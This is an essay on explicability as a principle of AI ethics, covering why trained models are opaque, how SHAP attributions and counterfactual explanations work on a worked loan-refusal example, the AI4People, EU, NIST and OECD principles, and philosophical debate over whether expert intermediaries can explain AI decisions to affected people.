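# Explicability as a requirement for trustworthy AI, and whether expert intermediaries can meet it

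## Why AI decisions are hard to explain, and two kinds of explanation

Explicability is a principle in AI ethics. It requires an AI system to be intelligible, meaning that someone can answer "How does it work?", and accountable, meaning that someone can answer "Who is responsible for the way it works?" The principle applies especially when organisations use AI to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. Few of those people could follow an engineer's account of the system, so some philosophers and governments want expert intermediaries, qualified people who examine AI systems and report on them to everyone else. How much these experts can do depends on why the systems are hard to explain and what the affected person needs an explanation for.

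Suppose a model scores a woman's loan application below the bank's cutoff, and a clerk tells her that the bank has refused. She wants to know whether the bank made a mistake, whether its grounds were fair, and what she could change before she applies again. The clerk has to decide whether to follow the score or overrule it, so he needs to know where the model tends to fail and what it leaves out, such as a debt she repaid last week. The engineer who built the model wants to find bugs, like a corrupted data field. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats these as separate roles and warns that a model explicable to someone in one role may be inexplicable to someone in another.

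Most research on explaining AI decisions has served engineers first, then expert users such as doctors. As a result, according to Asghari, Birner and colleagues in *What to explain when explaining is difficult?*, developers produce statements that help them debug their models but are of little use to an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal. A general description of the system would not help her much either, because she needs to know whether the decision in her case contained a legally significant error.

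### Written rules and trained models

Early AI systems ran on rules that people wrote down. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reproduces a rule from MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford: if a bacterium stains gram-negative and is round, there is strong evidence, weighted at 0.8, that it is Neisseria. Anyone who knows the vocabulary can check that rule and disagree with it. Humans still made the difficult judgements, such as what counts as round.

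To build a trained model, engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect past cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications and whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. Nobody writes the model's rules, which is useful because people can do many things they cannot write rules for. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) gives the example of recognising a cat, which we do easily although we are very bad at defining what makes something a cat. A model can be trained to recognise cats without such a definition, but the finished formula doesn't give us one.

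Wachter and colleagues trained a very small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student, and even that network had 941 weights. The largest models that Buijsman describes have up to a trillion. These models perform far too many calculations to follow, and the individual calculations have no readily understandable meaning, so their designers also struggle to interpret them.

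As of November 2024, 54.12% of European banks used AI to assess creditworthiness, according to a European Banking Authority figure cited in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025). But to estimate the probability of default, banks still mostly use logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted inputs, largely because people can understand it.

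### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and a mismatch between calculation in many dimensions and the meanings people reason with. The distinction is important for any proposal to use expert intermediaries because each source calls for a different remedy.

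COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again, is opaque because its owner keeps the model secret. Its documentation indicates that people could interpret the model if the owner published it, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A court order or a change in the law would be enough to remove this opacity.

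Lack of training is a separate obstacle. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) presents a loan-default model that consists of a single equation, which raises each of 42 facts about the borrower to some power and multiplies the results together. Nothing in the equation is secret, but most borrowers could not interpret it. An expert intermediary can clearly help here by interpreting it for them.

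The mismatch remains even when a well-trained engineer has every weight in the model. Many credit models add up the outputs of a large number of small decision trees, each of which may combine several inputs, so the effect of a borrower's debts on the score can depend on her payment history and on how long she has had credit. An engineer can rerun that calculation exactly and still be unable to say why the bank refused the borrower. An expert intermediary has the same problem, so she must use some further method to produce an explanation for the applicant, and that method's faults will affect what she reports.

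### One refusal, explained two ways

People use "explanation" to mean two things. A technical explanation describes a model's behaviour in the model's own terms, such as weights, formulas or scores for each input. A usable explanation lets an untrained person understand a decision well enough to accept, correct or contest it. A technical explanation can be completely accurate but still unusable. It can also seem usable when it isn't, as later evidence on readers will show.

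Take the refused applicant again and give her some numbers. The bank accepts applications that score 0.5 or more. Its model uses only income and debts, and these are the scores for the four combinations of her details with those of a typical applicant:

| | Typical debts | Her debts |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical income** | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Her income** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

She scores 0.2, which is 0.3 below the typical applicant. Which input is to blame?

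An attribution answers by giving each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with the typical applicant and put in the real applicant's details one at a time. If her income goes in first, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a change of +0.1, and her debts then take it from 0.6 to 0.2, a change of −0.4. If her debts go in first, they lower the score from 0.5 to 0.3, a change of −0.2, and her income then lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2, a change of −0.1. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the method averages them:

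- Income: (0.1 − 0.1) / 2 = 0
- Debts: (−0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = −0.3

The shares add up to the whole gap of −0.3, as the method guarantees. For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a group of inputs already filled in with the applicant's details, and *f(S)* is the score at that stage. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before input *i*.

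If the clerk sees "income: 0" on his screen and tells her that her income made no difference, he is wrong. With typical debts, her income would have raised the score by 0.1. With her actual debts, it lowered the score by 0.1, from the 0.3 she would have scored on a typical income. The zero is the average of these two opposite effects. The reversal need not be a fault in the model. If her income is above average, perhaps past borrowers with high incomes and large debts defaulted more often than people on ordinary pay with the same debts.

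Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance* that an input that never changes the score always gets a Shapley value of zero, but an input with a value of zero may still change the score, because its effects can cancel out. To their knowledge, nobody has established how often this happens in applications. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found models in which a relevant input gets a value of zero and an irrelevant input gets a nonzero value, and they report that neither is uncommon.

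One of their models is small enough to check by hand. It has three on/off inputs. If the first is on, the output copies the second; if the first is off, the output copies the third. Suppose the first is on, the second off and the third on. The output is off, and the third input played no part in it because the first is on. The Shapley formula nevertheless gives the third input a value of 0.125, because it also averages over imaginary cases in which the first input is off. Toy models like this one prove that the problem exists, but they give little evidence of how often it occurs in a bank. With dozens of finely graded inputs, an important input would rarely get a value of exactly zero, but partial cancellation could make its value small enough for a clerk to dismiss.

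An attribution also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The attribution above compared her with a typical applicant, but two other comparisons give different attributions that are also correct. Comparing her with someone who has her income but typical debts, and who scores 0.6, attributes the entire shortfall of 0.4 to her debts. Comparing her with someone who has her debts but a typical income, and who scores 0.3, gives a shortfall of 0.1 and attributes all of it to her income.

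Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had a recent serious payment failure and was using 53% of her available credit. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the payment failure was the leading reason for her low score. Her use of credit became the leading reason when the comparison group was narrow passes with payment histories more like hers, who used 27% of their credit on average, although neither her record nor the model had changed. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants of their right to them, and the official guidance describes more than one comparison group. Two lenders could therefore follow the guidance, run the same model and give the same person different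 main reasons.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, so it doesn't need to divide up the blame. The bank could tell our applicant that with typical debts, she would have scored 0.6 and been accepted. She can understand that without knowing what a weight is.

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit past cases. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues, who proposed such explanations for automated decisions, keep the weights fixed and adjust the applicant's details until the score reaches the target, with a penalty for moving far from their true values. Ideally, the search finds the smallest change that would be enough. The applicant may not need to reduce her debts all the way to "typical", since a smaller reduction might already get her to 0.5. The measure of distance has to be chosen carefully, because a crude one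 in the law-school example produced a counterfactual in which one student needed a grade-point average of 8.4.

They give counterfactuals three aims: to help people understand a decision, to contest it and to change the next one. A counterfactual can serve one aim without serving another, as in a Finnish case that Asghari and colleagues recount. The lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man with no negative credit record and at first denied that it had to give him a reason. An investigation then established that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or had lived in a city, or had spoken Swedish as his mother tongue. This was useless as advice on getting a loan but decisive as grounds for a complaint, and in 2018 a tribunal prohibited the practice as discrimination, under threat of a €100,000 fine.

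A counterfactual covers little of how a model makes decisions, so our applicant has learned something about her debts but nothing about her income. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, and they suggest giving people several counterfactuals at once. That is more useful to her, but the clerk still can't tell whether the model treats income sensibly in general.

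### Models simple enough to read

Lundberg and Lee remark that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself" before they turn to complicated models. Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should be made with simple models. She argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person reading it doesn't know whether their own case is one of them.

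Her main example is a model made up of three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A defendant can check his own case in seconds, and he can also object to the rules themselves, such as the use of sex in the first rule.

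Scorecards do the same for credit. In an illustration from Lumadjeng and colleagues, heavy use of available credit adds five points, short employment adds three and being young adds one, and the lender flags anyone with six or more. An applicant with the first two problems has eight points, and she can work out her own counterfactuals from the card. Fixing either problem would bring her under six.

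The bank apparently loses little accuracy by using a readable model on credit records. Schwartz and colleagues built readable models with ten inputs, 88.5% fewer than the full set, and these performed comparably to a standard black-box model on data from the lending platform Lending Club. Rudin limits her strongest claim to this sort of data, where each input is already meaningful. Individual pixels lack such meaning, and she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

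A simplified model can also misrepresent the original. Lumadjeng and colleagues reduced their 42-input equation to a seven-input rule that fits in a sentence. Across four financial datasets, they found that simplified rules could still predict well when they no longer reproduced the original model faithfully. A bank that decides by the long equation but shows its customers the short rule would be explaining a model it does not use. To explain its decisions accurately with the short rule, it has to use that rule to make them.

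### Trust and trustworthiness

Suppose the clerk's explanation satisfies the applicant and she leaves trusting the bank. Her trust is an attitude, and a smooth explanation can strengthen it without making the bank more trustworthy, that is, more deserving of trust. Cheon argues that developers have a moral duty to build systems that people would be right to trust, but no duty to increase trust as such, however good for business that may be.

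The philosophers Cheon draws on also separate trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Someone whose car fails to start is disappointed, but she has a grievance if a friend promised to drive her and didn't bother. Karen Jones argued in 2012 that being trustworthy towards someone in some domain requires both competence in that domain and responsiveness. Being responsive means taking the fact that the person is counting on you as a compelling reason to do what she is counting on you to do.

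A credit model can meet Jones's first condition but not the second, because it cannot treat anything as a reason. Cheon concludes that the proper object of trust is the whole arrangement of developers, bank, regulators and tests around the model. People can reasonably take a pill whose mechanism nobody knows if it has passed proper trials. Credit is different, in Cheon's view, because applicants count on a fair procedure as well as an accurate result. Even if Svea Ekonomi's statistics predicted defaults well, the man it refused had a grievance. Jones's conditions also apply to an expert intermediary. She must be able to examine the model, and she must treat the applicant's reliance on her as a reason to report what she finds, even when the bank is paying her.

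## The principle in its founding documents

AI ethics took the word "explicability" from AI4People, a European forum that started in February 2018. Its scientific committee of twelve experts, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, set out to advise policymakers. Many organisations had already published principles for AI, and the committee saw little use in writing another list from scratch. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) instead compared six existing lists to find what they shared.

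### From 47 principles to five

The six lists contain 47 principles by the committee's count. In a restatement from the following year, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) explain how they chose the lists. Each had to be recent, concern AI's effects on society as a whole, and come from a reputable organisation with many kinds of members. They left out five of the Asilomar AI Principles, which were about the conduct of research, but Asilomar was the longest list and still supplied 18 of the 47.

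The committee sorted the principles under four headings that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for medical ethics in 1979. Doctors should do good (beneficence), avoid doing harm (non-maleficence), respect patients' right to decide about their own treatment (autonomy) and distribute benefits and burdens fairly (justice). Most of the AI principles fitted these headings. The committee put calls for AI to serve the "common good" under beneficence, for example, and warnings about privacy under non-maleficence.

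The principles fitted under these headings partly because the headings are so broad. Justice alone covered correcting past discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting existing social institutions. Floridi and Cowls concede that the lists often use similar terms to mean different things. The overlap is good evidence that these organisations worried about the same topics, but weak evidence that they would agree about a particular case.

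One group of demands had no heading. In medicine it is clear who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, Floridi and colleagues asked whether "we" are the patient, the doctor or both, and answered that it depends on who "we" are, since a small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else. They found that all six lists respond to this inequality by asking that people be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them. These are the terms they cite:

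| List | Produced by | Term cited |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute and conference attendees | transparency |
| Montreal Declaration | University of Montreal | none |
| *Ethically Aligned Design* | IEEE, an engineers' association | transparency, accountability |
| Statement on AI and robotics | European Group on Ethics | accountability |
| *AI in the UK* | House of Lords committee | intelligibility |
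| Tenets | Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and academics | understandable and interpretable |

Only the IEEE list is cited for both "transparency" and "accountability". For the European Group on Ethics, the 2019 restatement replaces "accountability" with "transparency", and neither paper quotes a term from Montreal. The lists therefore support a general demand for openness about AI decisions, but it was largely Floridi's committee that joined two demands into one principle.

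### Two halves, and what they are for

The committee used the name explicability for a joint principle that combines intelligibility, which concerns knowledge, with accountability, which concerns ethics. An organisation can achieve one without the other. A bank might name a director who answers for every refusal by a model that nobody can understand, or it might publish a readable scorecard but let each department blame another for it.

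Floridi and colleagues argue that explicability makes the other four principles achievable. To make AI do good and avoid harm, they say, we have to understand what good or harm it is doing. To protect autonomy, we have to know how an AI system would act in our place before we let it decide for us. And to make AI just, we have to hold people and organisations accountable when something goes wrong, which requires some understanding of why.

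The argument depends heavily on who "we" refers to. A regulator with good statisticians could find out whether a credit model harms some group of borrowers, and the borrowers would benefit without understanding the model. That kind of knowledge can belong to society as a whole. Autonomy is harder to delegate, because a person who lets an AI system decide for her makes that choice herself and needs to know what she is choosing. Floridi and colleagues wanted to include ordinary people, and wrote that society must settle its relationship with AI on grounds "readily understandable to the proverbial person 'on the street'".

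Floridi and Cowls's 2019 restatement repeats the definition and the argument almost word for word, but adds that a system should be intelligible both to non-experts, such as patients or business customers, and to experts, such as product designers or engineers. Their examples leave out people in between, like the doctor or bank clerk who uses a system she didn't build. The paper also leaves open whether an expert's understanding can ever substitute for a customer's.

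### The European guidelines

The European Commission had meanwhile appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines. Its December 2018 draft adopted all five AI4People principles by name. Floridi was a member of the group, as he and Cowls disclose, so the group's choice did not independently confirm his framework.

Under the draft's principle of explicability, people "at varying levels of comprehension and expertise" should be able to understand AI systems, auditors should be able to examine both the algorithm and the supply of data behind it, and developers should be open about their intentions. A footnote slightly misstates AI4People's version of the principle, describing it as a combination of intelligibility and "explainability" and leaving out accountability. The error suggests that accountability is easily overlooked in a principle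 whose name sounds like a synonym for explanation.

The group presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 public comments. The guidelines list four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group had dropped beneficence but kept explicability, which now required organisations to make their processes transparent, to be open about what their systems can do and what they are for, and to make decisions explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

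Under the guidelines, how much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The group contrasted a poor shopping recommendation, which raises little ethical concern, with an assessment of whether a prisoner should get parole.

The group also accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases an organisation may have to take other measures, such as traceability, auditability and clear communication about the system's capabilities, and the system as a whole must still respect fundamental rights. For a bank whose credit model adds up hundreds of decision trees, traceability would mean recording which data and which version of the model produced each score. Auditability would mean letting someone assess the model, its data and its design, and clear communication would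 mean telling applicants what the model can and cannot do.

An applicant could receive all of this and still not know why the bank refused her. The auditor would learn much more than she did, so the fallback in effect moves the explanation from the person affected to an expert. The fallback is also hard to reconcile with the rule that more severe consequences call for more explicability. A parole decision calls for more than a shopping recommendation, but the group set no level of severity above which an organisation must not use a model it cannot explain. Rudin's advice to use readable models for high-stakes decisions would fill that gap.

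The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) turned the group's principles into seven requirements and placed the two halves of explicability under different ones. Transparency covers traceability and explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned", while accountability covers auditability and access to redress. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the enforceable European rights to an explanation come from legislation.

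Floridi and Cowls trace the influence of the guidelines further, to a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that reached 42 countries. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is more careful than AI4People about what people can expect. Developers and users of AI should give those affected plain information about the factors or logic behind an output "where feasible and useful". They should also provide information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them, and this item does not carry the same qualification. So even if the logic of a decision is too hard to explain, they still owe the person affected information she can use in a complaint.

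### Where the early documents use experts

Two of the Asilomar principles of 2017 concern transparency. Under the first, if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Under the second, an autonomous system involved in judicial decisions should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". The second principle doesn't mention the defendant, and it doesn't specify whether the authority is the judge, an appeal court or a technical expert, or what would make any of them competent.

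AI4People's twenty recommendations gave experts several jobs. The committee wanted professional associations to help write standards of explanation for each industry, auditors to look for unfair bias, and a new EU agency, modelled on the one for medicines, to evaluate AI products. It also proposed an "AI ombudsperson" to ensure that allegedly unfair uses were audited. For courts, where disclosing how a system works might endanger national security, it suggested tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof could show that an agency ran the same secret model on every defendant. This would ease the problem of secrecy but would not help the court understand the model.

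Two of the committee's proposals involved certification. The first was for an independent organisation to measure the trustworthiness of AI products and perhaps eventually certify the deserving ones. The second was for codes of conduct for people who work with data and AI, comparable to those for doctors and lawyers, together with trust labels for "ethical AI". The labels would apply to AI rather than to a person's competence, although the comparison with doctors and lawyers suggests licensed professionals. The AI HLEG's draft went a little further in that direction by advising organisations to have an internal and an external ethics expert accompany the design and use of a system.

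In all these roles, experts set standards, check systems or handle complaints, but they do not explain decisions to the people who receive them. AI4People called for individuals to be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation", so its experts supplement that right rather than replace it. A proposal for experts to understand AI in place of the public goes beyond AI4People, and its closest precedent in these documents is the European fallback.

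### Four tests for an explanation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, approached the subject as an engineering problem. It opened a discussion with a draft by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020), who start from the view that different users need different explanations. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, then set out the final version:

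1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. **Meaningful:** the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

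The second and third principles separate meaning from accuracy, which "intelligibility" combines. The 42-input loan equation explains a refusal accurately but not meaningfully. Its seven-input simplification is meaningful, but it is inaccurate if the bank still decides by the full equation. The bank needs an explanation that is both accurate and meaningful, and for a complicated model, improving one quality tends to make the other harder to achieve.

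NIST's principle of knowledge limits has no direct counterpart in the European definition. It is a valuable addition because anyone who has to act on a score, such as the clerk, needs to know when to ignore the model as well as how it works. But NIST's list has no principle of accountability. Its four principles set conditions for systems, so a system could meet them all while nobody answered for its decisions. The list is best used to test the intelligibility half of explicability, and expert intermediaries could apply it to their own reports as well as to the machine's output.

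### Is explicability a separate principle?

Some ethicists think the fifth principle is unnecessary. Frank Ursin, Cristian Timmermann and Florian Steger argued this in a 2021 article on AI in radiology, and Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, reconstructs their argument before replying to it. If doctors must do good and avoid harm, they must explain their reasoning, and developers should build systems that humans can oversee. If doctors must respect autonomy, they must help patients understand their situation and how it was assessed. If they must be just, patients need to be able to understand and appeal against decisions. On this argument, everything explicability demands follows from medicine's existing four principles.

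This derivation seems right, and is close to the reverse of AI4People's argument. Floridi and colleagues hold that AI cannot be just unless it is explicable. If so, anyone who accepts the principle of justice is also committed to explicability.

João Cortese and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explicability is a requirement about knowledge, not a principle. According to Adams, they hold that a moral principle is a general norm concerned with final ends, whereas explicability always serves some other principle. Their view has some support from Beauchamp, who described his and Childress's principles as the most general standards of conduct.

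Adams replies that this is the wrong standard. In the earlier form of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, principles sat between grand moral theories and everyday guidance. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about what makes an act right, but both can accept that a doctor should avoid doing harm, so they can work together without resolving that disagreement. Explicability could qualify as a principle in the same way. Adams thinks adherents of every plausible moral theory will agree that professionals must understand their tools to be responsible for harms and injustices, and the principle turns that agreement into demands on developers and doctors.

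Medical ethics also has a precedent for a principle that serves other principles. In 2005 Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle", which requires people to act so that the basic moral values support each other instead of conflicting. It is about the four existing principles of medical ethics and cannot be derived from them. Adams sees explicability as similar because it sets out the conditions under which doctors can apply and fulfil those four.

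Adams shows that a principle can be subordinate and still be a principle. But the test for what counts as a principle seems too easy to pass. All plausible moral theories also agree that hospitals should keep accurate records, which help doctors do good, avoid harm and treat patients fairly. If record-keeping is too specific to be a principle, Adams needs to explain why explicability, which applies to a single technology, is general enough. The comparison with DeMarco is also imperfect, because Ursin and colleagues have shown how to derive explicability from the other four principles. The claim that using a tool one cannot understand is always reckless is too strong, because doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody knows. This matters to philosophers such as Scott Robbins who would test AI systems rather than require explanations.

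The best argument for caring about explicability, whatever its rank, is an example Adams adapts from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A hospital uses a model to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that it can send the others home. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk. Those in the training records survived more often, but only because their hospitals had put them in intensive care. If the hospital follows the model, it will send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that kept the earlier ones alive.

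Checking the model's predictions against more records from the same hospitals wouldn't expose the mistake, since asthmatic patients survived more often in those records too. To catch it, someone has to see what the model has learned and know enough medicine to recognize that it is absurd. Adams adds that the asthma error is easy to spot, but an opaque model might contain others that nobody notices. A defender of the four principles can accept all of this and argue that using such a model recklessly risks harm, which non-maleficence already forbids.

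Adams also considers the complaint that requiring explicability of models but not of doctors is a double standard. Doctors often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and psychologists have found that people's accounts of their own actions can differ from the actual causes. Adams answers that even when a doctor can't explain a decision, we can explain it from outside, through the norms and training of the profession. That is true, but the way hospitals treat people with asthma also explains the asthma error from outside the model. The difference between doctors and models is therefore one of degree. People can teach and argue over a profession's norms, but a model's training data may contain regularities that nobody has thought to look for.

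A better reason to revise the five principles may be that the two halves of explicability need different remedies. Adams mentions a proposal by Michele Loi and colleagues to have separate principles of control, transparency and accountability. An example in the AI HLEG's draft supports separating the two halves. If a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may be enough to put things right, and no-fault insurance could pay without anyone finding out what went wrong. If the system discriminates against someone, the group thought that an explanation and an apology might matter at least as much as money. People can't sincerely apologise for discrimination without knowing whether they discriminated.

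## Objections to requiring explanations, and the replies

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a rule that AI must be explicable, though not to explanations themselves. He thinks such a rule would forbid harmless systems. A meteorologist might learn something from an explanation of an accurate weather model, but using the forecast without one wrongs nobody. Robbins also thinks the rule would leave no reason to use machine learning for the decisions that do need explaining.

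### Decisions and decision-makers

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on what was done, not on who or what did it. When his daughter hits her brother, he asks her why, because she hurt someone. When she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why, he doesn't press her. It would be odd to require children to be able to explain everything they do, and Robbins thinks the same is true of AI. A bank should be able to give a reason for refusing a loan, whether a clerk, a written rule or a trained model produced the refusal.

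A rule that covered all AI would also forbid useful systems that carry little risk. Banks use trained models to spot suspicious card payments, and a customer whose card stops working can confirm that the payment was hers. Another of Robbins's examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He argues that it cannot cause harm, since a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But in a footnote he raises the worry that operators who are used to the program may take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

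Cheon accepts much of this. He treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. He applies it only where a system's output has moral significance, as when it assesses people in ways that affect their lives, so a Go-playing program is exempt. Robbins anticipated this kind of restriction and replied that a principle limited to decisions that need explaining is no longer a principle about AI. That seems right, but it matters less than he suggests, because a bank that owes applicants reasons needs a system that can provide them, and only the developers can build one. Cheon therefore assigns the duty first to developers, then to the companies that order the systems and the regulators who oversee them.

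Cheon thinks several considerations can outweigh the duty to explain. Accuracy may matter more in medical diagnosis, and speed may matter more in an emergency. A full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal private information. He adds that explicability can conflict with fairness because simple models sometimes rely on stand-ins for race or sex. This example is weak, since a complicated model can do the same with less chance of anyone noticing. Cheon doesn't say how much weight each consideration should get, but he holds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. That condition is demanding. A bank, for example, would have to find out whether applicants would accept unexplained refusals in exchange for slightly better predictions.

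### The catch

Robbins named his catch after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. We require explanations so that people keep control of decisions that can do harm, which means being able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a model's output.
2. To have that control, a person must know which considerations led to the output and judge whether they were acceptable.
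3. Nobody can judge this without already knowing which considerations are acceptable for the decision.
4. Anyone who knows that can write those considerations into an ordinary program, whose reasoning is open from the start.
5. So a decision that needs an explanation does not need machine learning.

Suppose a loan officer receives an explanation with each output. He rejects the output if the explanation mentions that the applicant is short, and accepts it if the explanation mentions low debts relative to savings. Robbins argues that in that case the bank could have programmed a rule about debts and savings and left out height.

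The fourth step is the weak one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, point out that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to select students on college grades and an admission test alone, and still need data to learn which combination picks out the most talented. Likewise, a bank may be sure that income and debts are fair grounds for a lending decision without knowing how much debt is too much for someone on a given income.

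This reply justifies using machine learning but not using an opaque model, because logistic regression also learns its weights from past borrowers and people can read the result. A weaker version of Robbins's conclusion, close to Rudin's, therefore still holds: if a decision needs a reason and a readable model predicts about as well as an opaque one, the bank should use the readable one.

The third step also blurs the difference between recognising a bad reason and listing all the good ones in advance. People can often do the first without being able to do the second. A doctor would immediately reject what the pneumonia model had learned about asthma, even if she couldn't write down a complete rule for who will survive. Robbins does discuss considerations that nobody can judge on sight, such as a diagnostic model relying on a particular eye colour. Researchers would have to test whether the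 link was real, and if it was, they could add it to an ordinary program.

More recently, Robbins has come to doubt that anyone can get the true considerations out of an opaque model. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) compares methods such as SHAP to translation from a language that nobody knows, so that nobody can tell a good translation from a bad one. A bank can leave race out of a model's inputs, for example, but some combination of other inputs may stand in for it, and an attribution may not reveal this. The comparison with translation is slightly too strong, because researchers can check an explanation method on models small enough to work through by hand. Huang and Marques-Silva did this, and Shapley values performed badly. Robbins advises avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is a requirement, which leaves room for trained models that people can read.

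### Who should get the explanation

Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person who uses the system. If software highlights the parts of a brain scan that contributed most to a tumour diagnosis, the picture will probably mean nothing to the patient. The doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and so has to judge the grounds for it. Robbins makes the same point about a loan applicant whom a model rejects partly because of her high debt-to-income ratio. She can't tell whether her ratio is high enough to justify a refusal, because judging that takes knowledge of lending.

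Cheon replies that explanations serve two purposes, and control over the decision is only one of them. Decision-makers need explanations for their own autonomy, so that they can decide responsibly whether to follow the model. Decision recipients need them so that their trust in the process is warranted. Cheon concedes that the loan applicant may also need background knowledge before she can judge the refusal, but an explanation can be necessary without being sufficient.

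Suppose the bank tells her that debt payments take up 45% of her income, or €1,350 out of €3,000 a month. Robbins is right that she can't judge from this figure whether the refusal was fair. But she can see that the bank has counted a loan she paid off last week, which used to cost her €450 a month, so the correct figure is 30%. No lending expert would have known that she had repaid it. If the bank had refused her because of her sex or her mother tongue, as in the Finnish case, she could also have objected without knowing anything about lending. Her ignorance of lending matters only if the 45% is correct and she wants to know whether it is too much.

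Robbins grants in a footnote that people may need explanations to contest mistakes or to learn what they could change. He counts these as separate ethical goals, so part of the dispute is about what to call "explicability". The difference still matters in practice, because a bank could satisfy Robbins's version of the principle by explaining refusals only to its own staff.

His argument about competence also supports a broader conclusion than he draws, which is that experts should be involved whether or not they use the system. A clerk who reads scores off a screen may know little more about default rates than the applicant does. If explanations should go to people who can evaluate them, many should go to a credit analyst rather than the clerk.

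### The case for reliability

Other critics think that good test results can replace explanations. The philosopher Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), opposes the view that medical software can be trusted only if it is accurate and can also justify its recommendations using the causal knowledge and principles of medicine. Doctors often fail that standard themselves, since they have used many effective treatments without a theory of why they work. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, quotes London's warning that putting explainability ahead of accuracy can leave diseases undiagnosed and expose patients to unnecessary tests.

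London limits this claim to fields in which we know little about the underlying causes, as in much of medicine. The claim applies less well to credit, because disputes over a refusal are often about whether the bank may refuse for a certain reason at all, and better knowledge of what causes defaults would not settle them.

The usual comparison is with drugs. People have trusted paracetamol for decades, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Babic and colleagues attribute this trust to institutions such as clinical trials and regulators. They add that people would not trust an approved drug if they thought the regulator did not care about patients' safety. According to Cheon, people must also know when to take the drug and when not to.

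The comparison with drugs sets a high standard for AI. Regulators want to know whether patients who take a drug do better than similar patients who don't. An accuracy score on stored scans measures the software's outputs, not whether patients do better once doctors start using those outputs.

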